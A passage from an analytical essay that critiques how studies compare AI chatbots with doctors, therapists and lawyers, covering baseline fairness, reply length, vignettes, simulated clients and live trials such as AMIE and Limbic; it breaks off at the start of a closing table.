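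Information is harder to equalise. A doctor and a chatbot may receive the same three sentences about a patient, but the doctor would normally also read the patient's record, examine the patient and ask questions. Working without these puts the doctor at a greater disadvantage than the chatbot, which often starts from a short typed message.

Knowing about the contest works in the other direction. It may have made the therapists' replies about couples' problems better than their ordinary work.

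### Volunteer doctors on Reddit

The best-known comparison of doctors with a chatbot used a much weaker baseline. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify their credentials. The physicians posted their replies in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so they can't have known that anyone would compare their replies with ChatGPT's. In December the researchers pasted each question into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

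Three from a team of five licensed health professionals judged each pair of replies. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. On five-point scales, the chatbot averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, while the physicians averaged 3.26 and 2.15.

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. A typical physician's reply was probably shorter still, because the middle half ran from 17 to 62 words and a few long ones would have raised the average. One doctor told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye, "Sounds like you will be fine", then advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and when to seek care. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply.

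Another question came from someone who had hit their head on a metal bar. The doctor listed the warning signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. The raters scored the doctor's information slightly above the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored twice as high for empathy. In this case at least, their preference depended more on manner than on medical content.

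Ayers and colleagues acknowledged many of the study's weaknesses, including that the raters were also coauthors, that nobody had validated the two scales, and that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. They also noted that doctors may normally draw on an existing relationship with the patient. They concluded only that chatbots might help by drafting messages for clinicians to edit. In 2026, Quartz objected that the doctors were busy people for whom the forum was a small part of the day, and that the raters had no personal stake in the answers. It also stated as fact that the chatbot's advantage came from the length of its responses, and mistakenly called the average word counts medians.

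The data support that last claim only in part, because the chatbot's lead was smaller against longer physician replies but didn't disappear. Raters preferred the chatbot 71.4% of the time when the physician's reply was longer than the median, which implies about 86% for the shorter half. Against the longest quarter of physician replies, they preferred it 62.0% of the time.

However, even the longest quarter of the physicians' replies were shorter, on average, than the chatbot's. If all the physicians' replies averaged 52 words and three quarters of them were at least 17 words long, the longest quarter can't have averaged more than about 175. Nobody knows whether raters would still have preferred the chatbot if the physicians' replies had also averaged 211 words.

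To find out what separated the two sets of replies, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, had 11 research assistants code 65 of the original pairs for 13 features, without mentioning AI to them. The replies differed most in how hurried they seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11, a gap of 1.82 standard deviations. The chatbot's replies also contained more reassurance and more encouragement to follow up. A hurried tone is a fault in a message to a worried patient, but it may result from the setting rather than the doctor's skill.

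Ruben and colleagues also asked 1,454 members of the public to rate one reply each, as if they had asked the question themselves. The chatbot scored higher again on empathy, by 3.25 to 2.60, but this lead was less than half the original one. Before choosing their sample, the researchers excluded replies that asked the patient for more information, because those implied that the conversation would continue. Only 12 of the original 195 did so, but in a clinic, asking for more information is often the right first step.

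Researchers still use forum replies as a human baseline. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors compared replies by Reddit users tagged as physicians with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings in every domain except referencing. This result has the same limitation as Ayers's, even though the models are far newer.

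### How much of the lead is length?

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, Yong, Tung and colleagues (2024) provide numbers for estimating how much an extra word adds to a reply's rating. They gave ChatGPT-4 complaint emails that patients had sent to a hospital and that its patient relations department had already answered. Both sets of replies were rated by 188 people, 61% of them health workers. On ten-point scales, ChatGPT's median score was 8 for every quality, while the staff's was 4 for empathy and 5 for everything else.

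ChatGPT's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's 76. In a regression, each extra word went with an increase of 0.015 to 0.019 points, depending on the quality. The difference in length would therefore predict a difference in score of

(238 − 76) × 0.015 ≈ 2.4 points, up to

(238 − 76) × 0.019 ≈ 3.1 points

The actual gap was 3 points on most of the scales, so length seems to explain nearly all of it.

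This calculation is partly circular, though. Yong and colleagues seem to have pooled the replies from both sources, since they describe a separate analysis by author. If one source writes longer replies and also scores higher for some other reason, the difference in scores will appear in a pooled regression as an effect of length. Dividing the 3-point gap by the 162-word difference gives 0.0185 points per word, which is within the range the regression found. The regression could have produced such a figure even if length had no effect.

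The separate analysis is more informative. Longer replies by the staff scored higher than shorter ones, but ChatGPT's replies scored well whatever their length. If raters simply rewarded length, the longer ChatGPT replies should have done better too. Perhaps length was a sign of effort among the staff, who may have written more when they had looked into a complaint carefully. Or perhaps extra words help a reply of 50 words but add nothing after 200. ChatGPT's replies may also have been too similar in length, or too close to the top of the scale, for an effect to show. Unless length was merely a sign of effort, the staff might still have caught up by writing more.

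Clinicians also wrote much shorter replies than the AI in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, averaging 254 characters against 1,471. Length predicted raters' satisfaction with the clinicians' replies (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) but not significantly with the AI's (0.10). With only about 200 ratings on each side, this difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the link between length and satisfaction differs between clinicians and the AI.

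Some patients find physicians' replies too short. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians averaged 2.4 and the model 3.4, so the patients wanted longer answers than the physicians wrote and slightly shorter ones than the model wrote. They rated the physicians' answers almost as clear as the model's (4.6 and 4.8) but much less complete (3.4 and 4.5), so the model's extra length was mostly useful to them.

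Shorter replies sometimes do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers to real questions about medication, physicians outperformed ChatGPT even though their replies had a median length of 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. However, the three evaluators recognised the chatbot's responses at least 98.6% of the time, so distrust of AI may have helped the physicians.

The clearest test is to make the replies equally long. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had, although they mainly wanted to know whether people could tell the replies apart. A panel study could do the same and also ask a second group of doctors to write about 200 words. The first comparison would show whether the model or the doctors write better short replies, and the second would show whether doctors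 can write good long ones when asked.

### Specialists with unlimited time

In April 2026 OpenAI published results on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which a clinician asks a chatbot for help with patient care, documentation or medical research. Physicians set the baseline under much more generous conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reported that the company asked them to write their own responses to tasks in their specialty, with unlimited time and web access.

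The physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical literature. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1.

These conditions rule out the simplest objection to the Reddit study, that the doctors were in a hurry. But physicians who are allowed unlimited time may not use it, so the time they actually spent matters more. The tools were probably still unequal. The product outscored the physicians by 15 points and the plain model by about 11. The Decoder notes that nobody knows how much of those 11 points comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. Giving the physicians the same search tool would help answer that.

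OpenAI also chose the cases. About a third came from sessions in which doctors tried to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A question that a model answers badly may be easy for a specialist, so this selection may well have helped the physicians. The choice of task probably helped the model more, because each physician had to write the next message in a clinician's chat with an AI assistant, which is what a chatbot normally does but isn't part of a doctor's usual work.

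The scoring creates another inequality. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, and a response earns points for the criteria it meets, which favors thorough answers. A specialist might give a colleague the one recommendation that matters and lose points for omitting background, alternatives and caveats that the colleague already knows. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the same test, reports the length-adjusted score because length can influence automated evaluations. That adjustment reduces the advantage of padding, but a physician still has to guess which criteria are in the rubric.

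The model may have been better prepared than the physicians for what the rubrics reward. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that a network of physicians describes ideal responses, and that it uses their work to measure and improve its models. If the rubrics reflect the same ideas about a good response, the model was in effect trained toward the criteria used to grade it. The physicians' low score is also a reason to examine the rubrics. Specialists with unlimited time earned less than half the marks under criteria that other physicians wrote, so either their answers were poor or the criteria demand things that good doctors don't normally write. A blinded panel that compared the two sets of responses directly could help show which explanation is right.

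### Lawyers with two weeks

Lawyers had similarly generous conditions in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 test of AI products for legal research. A US law firm supplied lawyers, who received the same instructions as the products and had two weeks to answer 200 research questions using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the anonymised answers against reference answers from a group of law firms. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, citations for 40% and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69%, and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%.

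Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks because their answers were short. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the products, which suggests that they were often right but left out part of the reference answer. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers answered briefly and scored 18%, while the products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. The low mark seems fair, because the exceptions were part of the answer and the lawyers had cited a weak case.

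On another question, the lawyers scored 100% and the products between 3% and 80%. The question concerned a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood from experience that it was about securities, while some of the products answered it as a real estate question. Both were given the same wording, but the lawyers had context that made it clearer. However, the lawyers couldn't ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer often would before starting two hours of research.

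The selection of participants also favored the AI side. Vals AI let vendors withdraw a product before publication, and the vendors that had signed up for legal research in its previous study opted out of this one. Vendors that expect a bad score have a reason to withdraw, so the remaining products may be better than average.

Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those margins would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the headline scores show a lead of only 5 to 9 points. Vals AI may have compared the lawyers with the best product on each question, which could explain the difference because each human answer would then be compared with the best of four.

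The result also varies with the task. LawSites' *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) covers the previous Vals AI report, in which lawyers scored 70.1% on one task and an AI product called Oliver scored 55.2%, but Oliver did better than the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them.

### Baselines borrowed from other studies

Some researchers recruit no professionals and take the human baseline from earlier research. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener and colleagues compared a chatbot's scores on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, from its 65 sessions with students, to a meta-analysis of 18 studies of human therapists. The chatbot's sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 typed messages.

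Dolan reported an adjusted average of 38.1 for the chatbot and 40.3 for the therapists. The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, and worse on techniques specific to CBT.

The difference depended heavily on which human studies the researchers counted. Their abstract gives these comparisons:

| Human studies | Number of studies | Chatbot's lead, in standard deviations |
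|---|---|---|
| All in the comparison | 17 | −0.30 |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.08 |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.52 |

The chatbot's sessions are the same in every row. Six studies, presumably of low quality, don't have their own row. If all 17 studies counted equally, the therapists in those six would have led by about 1.2 standard deviations. Depending on the row, a reader could conclude that the chatbot was much better than human therapists, much worse or about the same. The high-quality studies are the most reasonable choice, and their small difference was not statistically significant. But its p-value of 0.506 implies a margin of error of about 0.25 standard deviations, so the chatbot may have been anywhere from a third of a standard deviation worse to slightly better.

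A borrowed baseline also leaves many differences between the studies uncontrolled. Herbener told Dolan that the clients' problems may have differed in type and severity, and that raters in different studies may follow different norms. Herbener's study excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, who would have been harder to treat. His raters read transcripts on a scale designed for audio or video, and they knew that the therapist was an AI. Any of these differences could change a score by more than the 2.2 points between the averages. In the programme that Goldberg and colleagues studied, therapists' average score nearly doubled after training, so the amount of training in the human sample can change the average by far more than 2.2 points.

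Researchers could fix part of this with little extra work by mixing transcripts of human sessions in with the chatbot's and having the same raters score both. If those raters gave the human sessions an average well above or below 40.3, their standards probably differed from those in the earlier studies. The clients would still differ, but differences in the raters' strictness would no longer affect the comparison.

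### How many professionals, and which ones?

Human baselines often come from very few people. The study by Acevedo and colleagues used one psychiatrist to represent the profession, Lamm's used four psychologists, and the study of couples' problems used 13 therapists. Vals AI wanted to measure the average lawyer but used lawyers from a single firm.

Collecting more work from the same few people helps only up to a point. If p professionals produce n transcripts between them, in equal numbers, the variance of their average score is

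σ²(professional)/p + σ²(session)/n

where the first term comes from lasting differences between professionals and the second from differences between one professional's sessions. Suppose that scores on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that therapists account for 12% of the variance, as Goldberg and colleagues found. Fifty transcripts then give these standard errors:

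| Design | Standard error of the human average |
|---|---|
| 1 therapist, 50 sessions | 3.7 points |
| 5 therapists, 10 sessions each | 2.0 points |
| 50 therapists, 1 session each | 1.4 points |

With one therapist, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and even thousands of sessions would hardly reduce it. The model adds no equivalent error if the claim is about that particular model, but a claim about "AI" in general would require a sample of models too.

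Even a large group of professionals can be the wrong one to compare with a model. Ayers and colleagues may have included as many as 195 different physicians, but all of them were volunteers on one forum. The professionals' specialty also matters. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. General physicians refer many such cases to specialists, so the result doesn't show that the tool is better than the doctors who would normally diagnose them.

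### Equal conditions or normal work?

Whether a baseline is fair depends on what the researchers want to know. To compare ability under equal conditions, they have to match time, length, information and tools as closely as they can. But for a hospital or a patient, it is often more useful to know whether professionals or the model do better when each works as usual. If doctors have two minutes for a message and a model can write 200 careful words in seconds, the doctors' lack of time is part of what patients experience, and giving them an extra hour would hide it.

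The Reddit study reasonably answers the second question for people who would otherwise post on r/AskDocs, but it answers neither question for patients who write to their own doctor. HealthBench Professional comes closer to answering the first. The typed session with a psychiatrist falls between the two, because the chatbot worked in its usual medium while the psychiatrist had to work without voice or facial cues. If the psychiatrist had lost, it would have been impossible to tell whether the cause was less skill or having to type.

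A test of normal work also has to reflect how professionals work now, including their use of AI. The Decoder cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which 72% of US doctors used AI in clinical practice, and Fierce Healthcare cites the association's figure of 81% for any professional use. Working without AI is therefore no longer normal for many doctors. The Vals AI study banned its lawyers from using generative AI, which makes sense if the aim is to compare the products with unaided lawyers, but a law firm may care more about whether its lawyers do better with the products than without them.

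Models don't always work alone in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used before sending them. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent. For these services, a panel should compare the edited message with what the clinician would have sent without a draft, and researchers should record how long each took.

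Researchers often don't report enough for readers to tell which question a study answers. In a position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and models robustly, although developers often use these baselines to claim "super-human" performance. They recommend ways to design, run and report a baseline, and provide a checklist for planning a study.

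*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report much the same details about the people in a human baseline as about graders. Developers must also report what resources those people had and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

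## Do ratings of written scenarios carry over to live conversation?

Most of the comparisons so far end after one reply. But clients and patients usually respond, and what the professional does next depends on what they say. Researchers can study this exchange in several ways, which differ mainly in how freely the other party can respond.

| Design | Who answers the professional or the model | What researchers hold constant | What they can't observe |
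|---|---|---|---|
| Single vignette | Nobody | The whole case | Anything after the first reply |
| Scripted exchange | A fixed list of messages | Every client message | How a client would react to a reply |
| Replay of an old session | A real client's earlier messages | The client's problem and words | How that client would have answered this counsellor |
| Simulated user | A language model playing a client | The description of the client | Whether people would behave this way |
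| Trained actor | A person who has learned a case | The case and its correct diagnosis | How ill or distressed people tell their story |
| Real person | The person seeking help | Little beyond the setting | What the same person would have said to the other side |

### Vignettes and scripted exchanges

A vignette gives every professional and model the same words, so differences between the replies must come from whoever wrote them. Vignettes are also inexpensive and put no patient at risk. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a 2026 systematic review, covers ten studies of models in therapeutic or supportive roles, and five of those studies used vignettes.

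The patient in a written vignette cannot answer questions. A doctor who would normally ask two questions before giving advice therefore gains nothing by asking them, and may do better to cover every likely case in one long reply. This makes a vignette a fair test when the real job is also to write one message, as on a medical forum, but a poor test of a consultation.

In a scripted exchange, the client sends several messages that stay the same regardless of the replies. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) used two scripted scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, the client's family and girlfriend are in conflict. In the other, a client describes depression and social anxiety and then mentions suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message before seeing the next.

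The researchers had sent the same messages to seven chatbots in May 2024. After writing their own replies, the therapists read and commented on six of the resulting logs, two each from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. Two members of the research team also recorded which techniques each therapist and chatbot message contained.

| Technique | Average uses by therapists | Average uses by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
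| Asking the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots wrote 3.6 times as many words, which gave them more room for every technique. The added length may account for many of their extra suggestions, but it can't explain why they asked for more detail only half as often.

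The therapists' questions went unanswered. If a therapist asked how long the couple had been together, the client's next message was the same as it would have been without the question. Likewise, a chatbot that gave poor advice never had to respond to a client who rejected it. The counts show that therapists and chatbots write differently, but not which approach would have helped the client more.

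Scholich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable as therapists. Their conclusion is based largely on comments from therapists who knew the replies came from chatbots, and nobody scored the therapists' own replies. The therapists' ranking of the chatbots also changed with the scenario. Pi came first and ChatGPT last on the family conflict, while ChatGPT came first on the scenario with suicidal thoughts. Only the difference on the second scenario was statistically significant, but if the study had used just one of these scenarios, either chatbot could have come first.

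The script did have the advantage of always reaching the suicidal message, so all seven chatbots had to respond to it. Only three gave a specific phone number for help, and two of those did so late. Current models may do better, but a fixed message is still a good way to test how a system handles a rare event.

### Replaying an old session

In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) wanted to use real clients' problems without exposing anyone in distress to an untested chatbot. They took 27 typed CBT sessions that clients of an online support platform had agreed to publish, and rebuilt each one with a GPT model in the counsellor's place. The model followed instructions that the platform's counsellors had refined over 109 practice sessions.

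Two researchers picked out the client's key messages about what had happened and what the client thought, felt and did, then entered them as answers to the model's questions. For example, when the model asked how a worry about a new job made the client feel, the researchers entered that the client felt "worried and stressed for the future", as the client had told the human counsellor.

Three licensed psychologists scored all 54 sessions on the CTRS without knowing which were which. These are the items for which the paper gives both averages:

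| CTRS item (0 to 6) | Human counsellors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Pacing | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Focus on key thoughts and behaviours | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Application of CBT techniques | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Collaboration | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Guided discovery | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The human counsellors were volunteers, not professionals, and the platform gives them 25 to 40 hours of training. The model set a clearer agenda than they did but did worse on every other measure in the table.

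The model's largest deficits were in guided discovery and collaboration, which depend heavily on how the client responds. But the client had written their lines to a person, in answer to that person's questions, and couldn't respond to the model. A better question from the model couldn't change the client's answer, and the client couldn't object to a lecture or point out that they had already tried a suggestion. This may have lowered the model's scores for its attempts to involve the client.

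In other places the replay may have helped the model, because some of the client's lines probably contain insights that the human counsellor had to work to draw out and the model did not. The choice of sessions may have helped the humans. The platform asked for permission to publish after each session, and clients who disliked their session may have been less likely to agree. It is unclear which side gained more overall.

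Iftikhar and colleagues argue that models outperform people at writing single replies but are weaker at leading whole sessions. The psychologists in their study complained that the model's long explanations turned the session into a lecture. Length may have helped chatbots in the Reddit study, but someone who welcomes one thorough answer could plausibly tire of ten in a row.

But the studies of single replies used different models, raters and human writers, so any of these could also explain the different results. A direct test would give one panel both the full sessions and single replies cut from them. If the panel preferred the model's single replies but the professionals' full sessions, the format would be the likely cause.

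The replay also revealed failures that would have been dangerous with a live client. When clients mentioned depression or self-harm, the model ended the session without directing them to other help. The human counsellors continued the session but also failed to refer the client to a professional.

### Simulated clients who cooperate

A simulated user is a language model that plays the client. Unlike the lines in a replay, it can respond to what the chatbot has just said, and researchers can run it as often as they like. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test a chatbot before any patient tried it (*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*). The chatbot is based on behavioural activation, a treatment in which people with depression plan activities that may improve their mood.

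GPT-4o played both the chatbot and the clients. The clients were based on four case descriptions and varied in seven characteristics, including how severe their depression was and how open they were to suggestions. Ten clinicians, two licensed and eight in advanced training, read 48 full sessions and scored them on a 14-item scale for this treatment. The scale runs from 0 to 6, and 3 counts as satisfactory.

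The chatbot averaged 4.03 and scored at least 3 on 13 of the 14 items. But the clinicians gave the simulated clients only 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. The clients readily named activities they enjoyed, even though the researchers had told roughly half of them to be unreceptive to suggestions. One clinician noted that real patients often begin by saying they don't know any activities they enjoy.

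Two sessions suggest how the chatbot would have handled harder clients. In one, the client kept asking general self-help questions, and in the other, the client kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question as it came but failed to return to the treatment, and the clinicians rated both sessions low on most items.

An average can hide this weakness. Suppose a chatbot scores 4.2 with cooperative clients and 1.5 with resistant ones. Its average is 4.1 if 2 of 48 clients resist, but falls to 2.85, below the satisfactory mark, if half of them do. The chatbot is the same in both cases, so its average depends largely on how many resistant clients the researchers created.

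The completion rate did not reflect the weakness either. Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that the chatbot completed all seven phases of the treatment in every session, including the two that went wrong. They checked completion partly by looking for phase markers that the chatbot itself wrote into the conversation, so a session could count as complete even if the treatment had broken down.

The safety scores have a similar gap. Clinicians gave 44 of the 48 sessions the top mark for safe messages. Some clients were described as having suicidal thoughts, but none of them stated these thoughts in a session, so the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions. The researchers recommend adding scripted clients who move from vague hopelessness to explicit suicidal thoughts. This would keep the flexibility of a simulated client while guaranteeing that the client discloses the thoughts.

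Using GPT-4o as both chatbot and client may also have prevented misunderstandings that would arise with human clients. Because no clinician treated the same simulated clients, we can't tell from the 4.03 score whether the chatbot did better or worse than a therapist would have.

### Actors and typed consultations

Medical schools have long tested students with actors who play patients, a format called the objective structured clinical examination. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) used this format to compare Google's chatbot AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 cases from India, Canada and the UK. For each case, an actor had one typed consultation of up to 20 minutes with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which.

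An actor can answer unexpected questions, while the case and its correct diagnosis stay fixed. After the consultations, AMIE and the physician each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. Three specialists in the relevant field, from a pool of 33, then scored both consultations with the correct diagnosis in front of them, but without being told which consultation was AMIE's.

AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis on each list or all of them. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Because the actors took part in the conversations, their ratings are evidence that AMIE's lead wasn't apparent only to people reading transcripts.

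Tu and colleagues then tried to find out why AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. They had AMIE diagnose from the physicians' conversations as well as its own, and used an automated grader to check the results. AMIE did about equally well with both, and better than the physicians. This suggests that the physicians gathered the necessary information about as well as AMIE did, but interpreted it less accurately.

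Gathering information is the part of diagnosis that most needs a live conversation, and AMIE and the doctors were roughly equal at it. So AMIE's lead in diagnosis might have been much the same if both had only read a written summary of each case.

The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who probably describe symptoms more clearly than most patients. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English. The cases were also unusual for primary care because nearly all involved a disease, whereas much of a primary care physician's work is ruling disease out. A chatbot that suggests disease too readily would lose few points in this test, but in practice it could send many healthy people for unnecessary investigations.

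Actors can also return for further appointments. A follow-up study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, compared AMIE with 21 physicians on 100 cases that each took several visits, so raters could judge how AMIE and the physicians managed a condition over time.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of AMIE interviewed real patients by typed chat in the days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended the appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

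The study had no comparison group for the interviews, because no patient had the same chat with a doctor. Physicians who read the transcripts rated nearly all of them favourably, but this doesn't show that AMIE interviewed patients as well as a doctor would have. The patients were also positive, though less so than the physicians who rated the same qualities.

Physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who later saw the patients, without knowing which were which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

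This result doesn't show that AMIE's lead in consultations with actors disappears with real patients, because the clinicians in Boston had the results of their own appointments, while AMIE had only a chat. The clinic had also sent them AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses. Of the 60 surveys they returned, 44 came from visits where they had been able to look at this material beforehand. Their diagnoses were therefore not an independent baseline, since AMIE's list may have improved them or made them more like AMIE's.

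The same problem affects the estimate of AMIE's accuracy. Eight weeks later, a panel worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records, and AMIE had listed it, or something very close, in 90% of cases. However, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. If a clinician had adopted a diagnosis from AMIE's list, the records would match the list even if the diagnosis was wrong. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these 52 patients than for the others. That could be because clinicians adopted its diagnoses, or because these patients' conditions were easier to recognise.

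No physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Brodeur and colleagues describe three times when the supervisor clarified or corrected something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six. The clinic had also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer and good English. The evidence supports the claim that AMIE can interview such patients under close supervision, but not that it would be equally safe alone.

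### The Limbic trial

Of the panel comparisons with professionals covered here, the trial by Rollwage and colleagues has the most realistic conversations. It randomly assigned 227 people to a live, unscripted session with an ordinary language model, the same model with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS. According to Emora Health, a care provider that summarised the trial for parents, the participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, all the sessions were typed, and there were six therapists.

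The agents with Limbic's software scored higher than both the therapists and the ordinary models. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these agents had easier clients, which was a possible explanation in Herbener's comparison of a chatbot with therapists from earlier studies. The same clinicians also scored both the AI agents and the therapists.

If a third of the participants met a therapist, there were about 76 sessions with the six therapists. With the figures used earlier (a standard deviation of 10 points on the CTRS, 12% of the variance due to therapists), their average score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Six therapists would then be enough to detect a large difference, provided that they are typical of the profession. The trial can't show whether they are typical, or how they would have done if they had been able to speak.

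According to Limbic's summary of the trial, 74.3% of the sessions with AI beat "the top 10% of human therapy sessions". This probably means that they scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of human sessions, but it could also mean that they beat the average of that top tenth, or every session in it.

On the most likely reading, the AI's average would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the therapists', if both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a similar spread. That is a very large difference. But if there were 76 human sessions, the cutoff for the top tenth would depend on only seven or eight of them. The summary also attributes the figure to "clinician wellbeing ratings", and it isn't clear how these relate to the CTRS total. Because the figure compares sessions, and there were only six therapists, it doesn't mean that the AI beat the top 10% of therapists.

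Limbic reports no statistically significant difference between participants' own ratings of the AI and the human therapists. This doesn't prove that the two were equal, but if participants had perceived a gap as large as the one in the clinicians' ratings, it would probably have shown up in their scores. Perhaps clinicians give credit for structure and technique that clients hardly notice, or the participants' questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to distinguish a good session from an excellent one.

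Limbic's trial found that clinicians preferred transcripts of single typed sessions with its AI agents to those of typed sessions with the therapists in the trial. Limbic, which sells the software, claims more than this when it describes the trial as the first to show that AI can "reach and exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance". A single session can't show whether a client comes back, does the homework or trusts the therapist with something harder a month later. Limbic also reports recovery rates among users of its app, but those come from outside the randomised trial.

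### When the user has to tell the model what matters

Some live studies measure what the user decides instead of how good the conversation looks. In February 2026, Bean and colleagues published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios. One was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out with friends (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do.

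404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people living in the UK to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use any other resource, such as an internet search.

When researchers tested the models without participants, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. But people who used the models identified relevant conditions in only roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes these results as no better than the control group's.

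The models' knowledge was lost in conversation partly because users often left out relevant information, misunderstood the advice or ignored it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). A vignette can't reveal these problems, because the model receives every important detail at once and nobody has to act on its answer.

An expert panel could miss failures in a conversation even with the full transcript. Suppose a user mentions a headache but not that it started suddenly, and the model gives sensible advice for an ordinary headache. Raters who see only the chat may rate the reply highly because it fits what the user typed. Raters who also had the full scenario could see what the model failed to ask, but they still wouldn't know what the user decided to do unless somebody recorded it.

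Bean's participants were acting out a written case rather than describing their own symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take the advice more seriously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the gap may have changed. The trial doesn't show that all medical chatbots lose most of their accuracy in conversation.

AMIE, by contrast, leads the interview, and in the study with actors, patients used about as many words with it as with the physicians. A system that asks for missing facts depends less on users knowing which facts matter. However, AMIE's actors had medical training and had learned a case to perform, while Bean's participants were members of the public. Testing both kinds of chatbot with both kinds of user would show how much of the difference comes from the system.

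### Which claims each design can support

The right design depends on the claim that researchers want to make.

| Claim | Design that can support it |
|---|---|
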